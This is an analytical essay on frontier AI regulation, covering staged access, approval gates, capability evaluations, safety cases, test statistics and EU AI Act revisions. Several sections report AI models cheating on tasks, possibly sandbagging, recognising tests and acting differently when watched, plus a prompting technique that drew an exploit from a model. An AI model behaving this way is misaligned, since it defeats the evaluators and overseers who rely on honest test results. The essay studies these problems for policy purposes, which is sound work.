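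This arrangement has two gates, and the developer controls both. It releases the model to the general public only with safeguards it considers good enough, and it offers the less restricted version only to users who show who they are and what they intend to do. The developer can therefore give some users access to a dangerous ability without giving it to everyone, which lets defenders use the ability before attackers have it.

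In June 2026 the US government overruled one of those decisions. When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build adequate safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public in June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, producing an exploit. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user.

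On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected American organisations. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Restoring Mythos 5 before Fable 5 makes sense if the danger depends as much on the user as on the model. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It added that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

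The order had much the same effect as a suspension under *Certified Safe*, although the model had no certificate. Officials relied on export controls and negotiated the terms of the model's return over weeks. With a certification basis, Anthropic could have known beforehand which findings would take the model off the market and which test would allow its return. The Amazon technique would still have been unforeseen, but the response could have been faster and less dependent on who was negotiating.

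Staged access also depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and a classifier is separate software, so a thief who copied the weights of either would have the model without the classifier. For the same reason, staged access is impossible once a developer publishes the weights.

### Whether AI meets the conditions for approval

Every strict gate depends on the regulator being able to tell what it is approving. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether that is realistic. Daniel Carpenter has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an agency on which many licensing proposals are modeled. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. A drug company runs the tests the regulator wants because it needs the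 approval. It also has reason to behave well, since much of its future profit depends on drugs the same regulator has yet to approve. But the system relies on conditions that hold for medicines and may not hold for AI.

One condition is an identifiable product. A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model can change after release, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Unlike an abandoned drug, which can be stored with little risk, an abandoned model is still worth stealing.

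Salvador proposes approving a model for a named setting, so that the card covers the safeguards as well as the weights. The 2026 releases suggest that this can work. In its system card for the June versions, Anthropic (2026) described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two "configurations" of one model, which a regulator could certify separately. This approach works while the developer runs the model on its own servers, but not for published weights, because users can remove the safeguards themselves, for as little as $200 in one case that CFG cites.

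To approve a product, regulators must also be able to measure its risks. Drug regulators know that a new medicine may damage the liver, and they have established ways to count how often it does. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can put probabilities on the known dangers of frontier AI, and they expect other dangers that nobody has imagined. They compare AI red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

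Salvador replies that a regulator may not need exact numbers. It could require developers to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided the remaining risk is below a clearly unacceptable level. Controlled test environments might also fairly quickly produce some of the data that medicine and aviation took decades to accumulate. But a long list of requirements would still be a problem. Salvador mentions a proposal to give each safety claim a probability, for example 99.7 per cent, and combine them. If a certification basis has 100 independent requirements and the regulator is 99.7 per cent sure that a model meets each one, the chance that it meets all of them is 0.997^100, or about 74 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure that the model meets them all, the regulator would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure of each. By comparison, the FAA requires the expected number of casualties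 from a commercial space launch to be no more than 0.0001.

That calculation also leaves out any danger missing from the list. Salvador considers writing a complete list perhaps the most threatening obstacle to the whole scheme. The new Fable 5 classifier is a small example, because Anthropic could measure how well it stopped a known technique but not how many unknown techniques remained. This is the most serious of Carpenter and Ezell's objections, and they lean towards that view themselves. It applies most strongly to a gate that certifies a model as safe in general, and much less to one that tests whether a model can do one specified dangerous thing.

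Finally, the regulator has to be able to observe development and testing. A drug trial involves hospitals, patients and outside statisticians, so a company can hardly hide it, but an AI company can train and test a model and keep the results to itself. Banks also conduct their business in private, but Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face nothing comparable.

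The usual reply is that frontier training needs so many chips and so much electricity and money that data-centre operators or officials will notice it. The two authors accept that this could help, though it would not reach developers in countries with weaker rules. The argument has also weakened somewhat since 2024, as training has become more efficient and outside analysts have misjudged the size of Anthropic's runs. A regulator also needs records and people on site to learn which tests a company ran and what its engineers do with the finished model, because watching the data centre reveals neither.

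Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this proves approval regulation impossible. American drug law began without a veto over new drugs, and the FDA's methods developed along with statistics and clinical research. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and learn what they need to know before taking on the power to refuse approval. They also concede that learning from experience has a limit in AI, because the worst accidents may leave no good way to recover and apply the lesson.

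## Evaluations at each milestone and what they can show

A gate that tests for one specified danger avoids Carpenter and Ezell's most serious objections, but someone still has to design the test. *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments as one of the five major challenges for approval regulation. An evaluation measures what a model can do, or what it tends to do, under conditions the evaluators choose. At a milestone, the score also changes the developer's duties, so the regulator and the developer need to agree beforehand on what each score will mean.

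### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators start with a threat, such as a criminal gang with ordinary computing skills using a model to shut down a hospital's network. They then set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. In this example, the threshold might be the point at which the model lets the gang do what would otherwise take a team of experts. Evaluators can't test this on a real hospital, so they need substitute tasks.

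METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a policy template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, recommends testing models on tasks that look like prerequisites for the dangerous ability. Failure on such a task is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. For example, a model that cannot find a known flaw in a small program is very unlikely to carry out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A model that finds the flaw may still be unable to navigate a real network, so success mostly means that the evaluators need a harder test.

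The evaluators also set a warning level below the threshold. Under METR's template, a developer publishes the score below which it is confident that a model has not reached the threshold, and its best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. The cyber module that covered Larkspur had no warning level, only the milestone at 20 networks. Larkspur went from 11 networks to 23 in three months, so Calder learned that it needed stricter safeguards only after it had a model that required them. With a warning level at 10, Calder could have spent those three months preparing.

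METR's standard for elicitation is the effort that a malicious person might make with full access to the model's weights and code. This can mean training the model further so that it attempts harmful tasks, writing better prompts, adding software tools, or running several copies together. The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds on 10 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one success. A test that allowed one attempt per task would measure a success rate of 10 per cent.

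Scoring can take longer than running the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation's staff run its software tests. They connect the model to its tools and adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but the software breaks and some tasks are faulty. Staff also check whether the model had enough computation to finish, and whether it earned any marks by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the work. All this takes at least one to two weeks.

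The decision needs a margin for error. Suppose Larkspur had broken into 17 of the 40 networks. With so few networks, the score could vary by chance by about six in either direction, depending on which ones the evaluators built, so they could not conclude that Larkspur is below the milestone of 20. METR's template puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous ability, the developer must put the matching safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can put them in place.

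### Cheap tests first

A developer using METR's template starts with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark, as a quick filter. To pass, the model must score below the best models of early 2024 on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It must score well below both those models and human experts on subjects closer to the dangers, such as laboratory procedures and finding software flaws. The developer also must not have specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

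METR leaves the limits blank but lists earlier scores as a guide. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79 per cent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 per cent and its older GPT-4o 57.4 per cent. If a developer set its limit at 50 per cent, a model that scored as well as GPT-4o would need the more expensive tests, even though its score would be far below the experts'.

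A model that exceeds any of these limits moves on to the full evaluation. For chemical and biological weapons, METR suggests a trial in which people without expertise carry out harmless tasks that need similar skills, with and without the model's help. Before training a leading model further, the developer must also argue that the next round will not take the model past a threshold for which safeguards are not ready, and an outside reviewer must approve the argument. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development until it can.

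The developer repeats the full evaluation when a model has at least four times the *effective compute* of the last one tested, and at least every six months. Effective compute counts efficiency gains as extra computation. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and training runs stay the same size, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 6 = 0.77 years, or about nine months, so the six-month limit comes first. If training runs also triple in size each year, effective compute grows 18-fold a year and a fourfold increase takes just under six months.

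### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

A good evaluation result can support the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that the safeguards around the model work, or that the model will not misbehave even when it could.

The claim that a model lacks an ability is the easiest to test, because evaluators can push the model as hard as they like and a single clear success refutes the claim. Its main weakness is that poor elicitation can miss an ability the model has. The claim also tends to become outdated, since the next model may succeed where this one failed.

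Once a model has the ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards. To test safeguards against misuse, evaluators hire people to try to get past them, as Calder did before releasing Larkspur. Other safeguards protect against the model itself. To test these, evaluators can instruct a model to attempt sabotage inside a closed test environment and count how many attempts the company's monitors catch. Researchers call this approach *control*, because the safeguards are supposed to work even if the model is trying to defeat them. Both kinds of test cover only the attacks that the testers thought of and had the skill to carry out.

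It is much harder to show that a model will not misbehave. Evaluators can tell a model to do its best on a hacking task, and they can pay people to attack a filter, but they cannot instruct a model to reveal how it behaves without instructions. They have to construct situations in which misbehaviour would be useful to the model, then watch what it does. Those situations are a tiny sample of what the model will meet in use, and evaluators cannot offer it real power without creating danger. The worst behaviour may also be very rare. If the model recognises the test, it may behave well for that reason alone.

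### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It connects test results to a decision at a gate. Under METR's template, a developer makes a safety case before internally using a model that could automate AI research. The developer may base it on inability, control or *alignment* (the model having the goals its developer intended).

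Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* shows how an inability case works. It concerns scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue a goal its developer did not intend. The researchers argue that to scheme successfully, a model must be able to work out and use facts about its own deployment, and to reason about oversight and get around it. They tested the latest Gemini models for both abilities. Because the models failed the tests, the researchers concluded that the models very likely could not scheme successfully in use.

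A reviewer can challenge each step separately, which is much of the value of writing the argument down. The reviewer might object that some way of scheming needs less stealth than the researchers supposed, or that the model failed the tests on purpose. A model capable of scheming is the kind most likely to fail on purpose, so the case needs some evidence that does not come from the test scores.

METR looked for such evidence when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that neither the scores nor the monitoring results were misleading. Without enough access to check such answers, outside assessors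 have to trust the developer.

A safety case should also state what would overturn it. If a later Gemini model passed the stealth tests, Google DeepMind could no longer argue that the model is incapable of scheming, and would have to rely on monitoring or on evidence about the model's goals. As models improve, developers will have to depend more on these harder arguments.

### How much a clean record proves

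Suppose a safeguard fails on a proportion *p* of attacks. The chance of *n* independent attacks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

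After 300 trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 300 trials would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. A safeguard with a 1 per cent failure rate would let through about 10,000 of a million similar attacks. To lower the bound to one in a million, evaluators would need about three million trials with no failures.

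Small tests provide much weaker evidence. When ten testers failed to get past Larkspur's filter, the regulator allowed the release. The approximation is poor for small *n*, but the exact formula gives a bound of 26 per cent, so the result is consistent with one in four such testers being able to get past the filter. A few safeguard failures also raise the bound considerably. If a company's monitors catch 99 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, the true miss rate could be as high as 4.7 per cent.

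These figures assume that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task often aren't. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If evaluators reach 300 trials by running 50 scenarios six times each, and each scenario always gives the same result, they have only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

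Attackers search for a method that works and then reuse or share it, so a weakness that appears once in a thousand random trials can become one they exploit reliably. A developer can also accidentally invalidate the statistics by retraining the model until it passes a particular set of trials and then counting those trials as evidence. It is worse if the model detects that it is being tested, because this can affect every trial. In that case, more trials lower the bound on the failure rate without making the result more trustworthy.

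### How often to test

An evaluation describes a model on the day of the test, so a regulator also has to decide when the next one is due. If ability doubles every *D* months, a developer whose best model is at level *H* today will have one at *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months. Setting this equal to the threshold *T* gives the time available:

*t* = *D* × log2(*T*/*H*)

METR's time horizons can illustrate this. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported the 3.6-month doubling time and found that the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If a regulator set a threshold at 108 hours, a number chosen only for illustration, models would be two doublings away from it, since 108 is four times 27, and *t* would be 3.6 × 2 = 7.2 months.

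The evaluation has to finish before then. METR's one to two weeks covers only its own software tasks, and a trial with human volunteers takes longer to organise. If testing and the decision together take a month and a half, evaluators must start within 5.7 months. Other assumptions change that date a good deal:

| Assumption | Months until a model reaches 108 hours | Latest start for the evaluation, in months from now |
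|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| True horizon 2.3 times higher (62 hours) | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| True horizon 2.3 times lower (12 hours) | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 14.0 | 12.5 |

The factor of 2.3 is ErnestScribbler's allowance for systematic error in the human times. It matters most if the threshold comes from outside the test, for example from an estimate that a certain attack takes an expert 108 hours. If the regulator defines the threshold by performance on the same tasks, the error affects both numbers and largely cancels. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure and found the seven-month doubling time for the period since 2019. A regulator still relying on that figure in November 2026 would have scheduled the test more than five months after models reached the threshold.

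Public models are also weak evidence of what a developer has in-house. If its best internal model is one doubling ahead of the public ones, the developer has 3.6 months instead of 7.2.

The same formula can set the warning level. If a developer tests every *I* months and needs *E* months to evaluate and decide, a model just under the warning level must not be able to reach the threshold in *I* + *E* months. The warning level is therefore *T* / 2^((*I* + *E*)/*D*). If the developer tests every three months and needs 1.5 months to evaluate and decide, the warning level is 108 / 2^1.25, or about 45 hours. If it tests every six months, as in METR's template, the level falls to about 25 hours, which the best public models have already passed.

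The formula treats each doubling as an equal step, which is not always true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so a tenfold advance from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost regularly with task length. This supports using the formula for long tasks, though evaluators have far fewer long tasks to check it on.

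### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

Some recent evidence suggests evaluations understate what models can do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model what the evaluation was meant to measure raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered it. The experiment tested safe conduct, not dangerous ability, but a model that misunderstands the purpose of a capability test may also score badly at something it can do.

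Scoring can also introduce bias. METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging the times of successful human attempts. When ErnestScribbler also accounted for failed attempts, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. If that correction applied to the 27-hour figure, the true horizon would be about 35 to 40 hours, and models would reach the illustrative threshold between one and two months sooner.

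A test becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it and evaluators can no longer tell how strong they are. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, but had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 long ones. A few weeks later it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range spans more than a year of progress. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A regulator with a threshold at 20 hours would have learned little from that test just when models might be reaching the threshold.

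When models become too capable for existing tests, evaluators add longer and harder tasks, as METR did in November, but people still have to write them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

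Tests can exaggerate ability as well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Much of that work is messier than a benchmark task and harder to mark. If a danger depends on similar work, a threshold set in METR's hours will trigger safeguards early, which costs money but does little harm. The gap is less reassuring for hacking, which is more like a benchmark task in that an attacker can often see at once whether an attempt has worked.

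### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by asking the model to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of this kind, with 1,000 transcripts and nine frontier models. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting.

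Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so *EvalDetectBench* treats stated recognition as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with a simple classifier trained on their internal activity. In all six, the classifier distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance, which suggests that the models represent the difference internally.

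A test can still be valid when the model recognizes it. An evaluator needs to know whether the model would have acted differently if it hadn't recognized the test, and the evidence is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but the model's belief about the test's purpose did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on reasoning models, in which a model's remark that it was being tested made little difference to what it then did.

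Newer models may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs without a note that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, and in 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the note and 53 per cent with it. The pseudonymous author ran the experiment in a couple of days, on one artificial task, and calls it very tentative. The result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first appears, because the note also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring.

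Anthropic's own audit supports this. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the scores indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published almost nothing on how far the behaviour changed or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a regulator needs to know the size and direction of a bias to allow for it, and the 43 per cent figure is only an estimate of how often the bias may be present.

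One response is to measure that bias directly. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluations and real use, which gives a regulator a check on test results, though only after people have started using the model. Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An evaluator of a new model would need access to its internals to use this method, and would not know in advance what the hidden behaviour was, as Hua and colleagues did.

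Developers can also rely less on tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by running "auditing agents", AI systems that search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it detects misbehaviour only after the model has had a chance to cause harm. It is therefore more suitable during a stage of limited internal use than for deciding whether to allow that use.

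Sometimes evaluators cannot reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A rule with a gate has to cover that outcome, or the developer and regulator will argue about it after the model is finished. METR's template already has a default for dangerous abilities, which is to assume that the model has any that evaluators cannot rule out. A regulator could do the same for behaviour by treating an inconclusive alignment test as a failed one. The developer could then pass the gate only with safeguards that would work even if the model misbehaved.

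## Splitting the rules into parts that can be updated separately

The regulator in the invented example could replace Larkspur's outdated cyber test without going back to parliament because the test was in a module outside the statute. Drafters can divide rules this way by legal level, with the aims in a statute, developers' duties in a regulation or code, and the methods for meeting those duties in a technical standard.

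They can also divide rules by subject, with separate modules for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, security of the weights, and incident reporting. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), does both. The statute would name five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A regulator would write the minimum standards for each and could add a sixth area, but only Congress could remove one.

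### Principles and specific rules

Drafters then have to decide how much detail each level should contain. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a specific rule that forbids driving faster than 70 miles an hour and a principle that tells people to drive at a reasonable speed. For frontier AI, a rule might require a developer to follow a certain test protocol before release, while a principle might require only that its models be safe and secure.

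Specific rules, such as speed limits, give companies certainty and are cheap to enforce because both sides can check compliance. But the people who write them must already know what conduct reduces the risk, and must revise the rules when different conduct is needed. Companies may also follow the wording of a rule without reducing the risk, or look for loopholes. A broad principle needs less revision and leaves a developer free to invent a better safeguard, but the developer cannot be sure that it has complied, and the regulator has to judge each case separately.

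Schuett and colleagues propose deciding separately how specific each requirement should be. A requirement can be specific if experts understand the risk and know what reduces it. The detail should come from whichever body has the expertise, can revise it quickly, and has incentives close to the public's. In 2024 they thought it was too early to make most requirements for frontier AI specific. They advised legislators to start with principles, have regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and hire experts urgently. The requirements should become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators gain experience. A few could be specific from the start, such as those listing the kinds of information a developer must report about its models.

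This advice depends on regulators finding it easier to judge a company's safety plan than to write detailed rules. That is plausible, since a reviewer can find a flaw in a safety case without knowing how to fix it. But reviewing requires staff, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before it gained powers to demand access to frontier models.

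A harder problem is that developers' incentives differ from the public's. Developers may interpret a vague principle in their own favour, but they may also exploit a precise rule. Schuett and colleagues leave open which concern is stronger. They also note that American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. But nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, started out knowing more than the industry did.

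### Delegated powers and scheduled reviews

A legislature can delegate to an executive body the power to amend certain parts of a law. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, restates the procedure. After the Commission adopts a change, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this period to six months or revoke the delegated power. A company directly affected by the change can ask the EU courts to annul it, for example by arguing that the Commission exceeded its power. The new threshold would normally apply during the case.

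Three to six months is quick for a law, but AI can change substantially in that time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by 36 per cent in three months (1 − 6^−0.25) and by 59 per cent in six. A threshold meant to track that ability would therefore be between 1.6 and 2.4 times too high when it took effect, unless the Commission had allowed for the delay in setting it.

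The lack of a deadline has caused a longer delay. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note listing a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged one, and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

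California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, but the department can only recommend changes. The definition stays the same until the legislature passes a bill. A court could order the department to produce a late report, but a developer would have little to challenge because the report changes nobody's duties. The yearly deadline still helps because it puts the question before legislators even if nobody has lobbied for a change.

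ARI would combine the two approaches by requiring the regulator to review and adjust the compute threshold on a fixed cycle. The regulator would also revise the minimum safety standards on a cycle, and no revision could lower the public's safety margin. This rule would make it harder for companies to lobby for weaker standards. But when the regulator replaces an outdated test, it may be hard to tell whether the margin has fallen. If the old cyber test required safeguards at 20 networks out of 40, and the new one requires them at 5 much harder networks, both sides could make a reasonable case in court.

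A review cycle is also too slow for a sudden danger. ARI would let named senior officials immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The US government's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026. Under ARI's procedure, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep them in place.

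### Expiry dates and automatic clauses

An expiry date makes a legislature act if it wants to keep a rule. ARI's whole regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part before then. The Commission's delegated power over the compute threshold lasts five years, but it is renewed automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

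If legislators cannot agree, the Commission would keep its power, while ARI's regime would expire, and no court could order Congress to renew it. Expiry is a poor default for a danger that may well be greater in nine years than it is now. An expiry date is better suited to a single test. A cyber test could lapse after a year unless the regulator confirmed that it still separated strong models from weaker ones. If it lapsed, the stricter duties would apply to everyone until a replacement was ready, which would give developers a reason to help write the new test.

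Automatic clauses go further by changing duties without a new decision from the legislature. *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany's article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest, proposes that legislators pass such clauses now for several possible futures. A *trigger* imposes a duty when a condition is met. For example, a law could ban developers from training models on material about human psychological weaknesses once the models reach a chosen benchmark. A *sliding scale* tightens a duty gradually. A *decision tree* sets different rules for different outcomes, so a law might restrict children's access to AI if it harmed their education and fund its use in schools if it helped.

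Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, argues that this would let legislators act before a problem becomes hard to control and let companies know in advance how the rules will change. He contrasts it with companies' voluntary promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability. Those promises do not bind every developer, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Regulators of medical software already use a related method, in which a company agrees on future changes with them in advance.

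An automatic clause takes effect once someone establishes that its condition has been met, so whoever does the measuring has a lot of power. A developer that disliked the result would probably challenge the measurement in court. It would often have a good case, because chance alone can move a score like Larkspur's by several networks, and a trigger at 20 would treat a score of 19 very differently from one of 20.

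A sliding scale makes an error in counting networks less expensive. Suppose the safeguards required at 20 networks cost $20 million. Under a trigger, an error of one network could cost Calder the whole amount. If the required spending instead rose by $1 million per network, the same error would cost $1 million. But some duties cannot be scaled this way because they concern a yes-or-no choice, such as whether an engineer connects a model to the open internet.

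### The EU AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act divides its rules by subject into bans on certain practices, duties for high-risk systems, and duties for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks including cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

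The Act states these duties broadly and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign the chapters separately, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter requires developers to assess four named risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also includes commitments on security and incident reporting. For example, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. Drafters could shorten either deadline without changing how developers assess biological risk.

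The code is easier to revise than the Act but has less legal force. A company that follows an official European technical standard can be presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament and Council note that the code gives no such presumption, although a developer can rely on it to show compliance if the Commission has found it adequate. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal implementing act. The duties in the Act itself are binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

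The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day, but the technical standards companies needed were late, and so were many national authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a clause that would start the duties automatically. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that they would begin six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, after the Commission decided that adequate support for compliance existed. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) criticised the uncertain timing. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that businesses faced a "moving target", because the Commission could also bring the duties in early.

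Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The Council agreed its negotiating position in March 2026, according to EPRS (2026), the Parliament's research service, and Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament (2026)). The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, about eight months after the Commission proposed it and six days before the original deadline. Until then, companies had to prepare for the original deadline even though legislators were planning to replace it.

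The dispute over the automatic clause shows a limit to Skladany's claim that such clauses give companies stability. A developer can watch its own models approach a capability trigger, but a company selling hiring software had no comparable way to predict when the Commission would decide that the standards were ready.

### Adaptation or retreat

The Omnibus left much of the Act in place. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule, and legislators added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review says it would be a mistake to see the Omnibus as a broad pause. The Omnibus did loosen one duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding, without having to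 guarantee any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, therefore goes slightly too far when it says that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force.

The delay can be seen as adaptation because legislators responded to what they had learned. The European Parliament and Council say that compliance had been more burdensome than expected because standards and authorities were missing, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. Forcing companies to comply before anyone had explained how might have produced a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

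But this was not planned adaptation as McCray and colleagues define it, with a review promised in advance and a systematic effort to gather evidence for it. The high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody could know whether they worked. Legislators had learned that the institutions supporting the law were late, which is little evidence about whether the risks were smaller than they had thought. The new dates also do not depend on progress, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, and no sooner if they are ready early.

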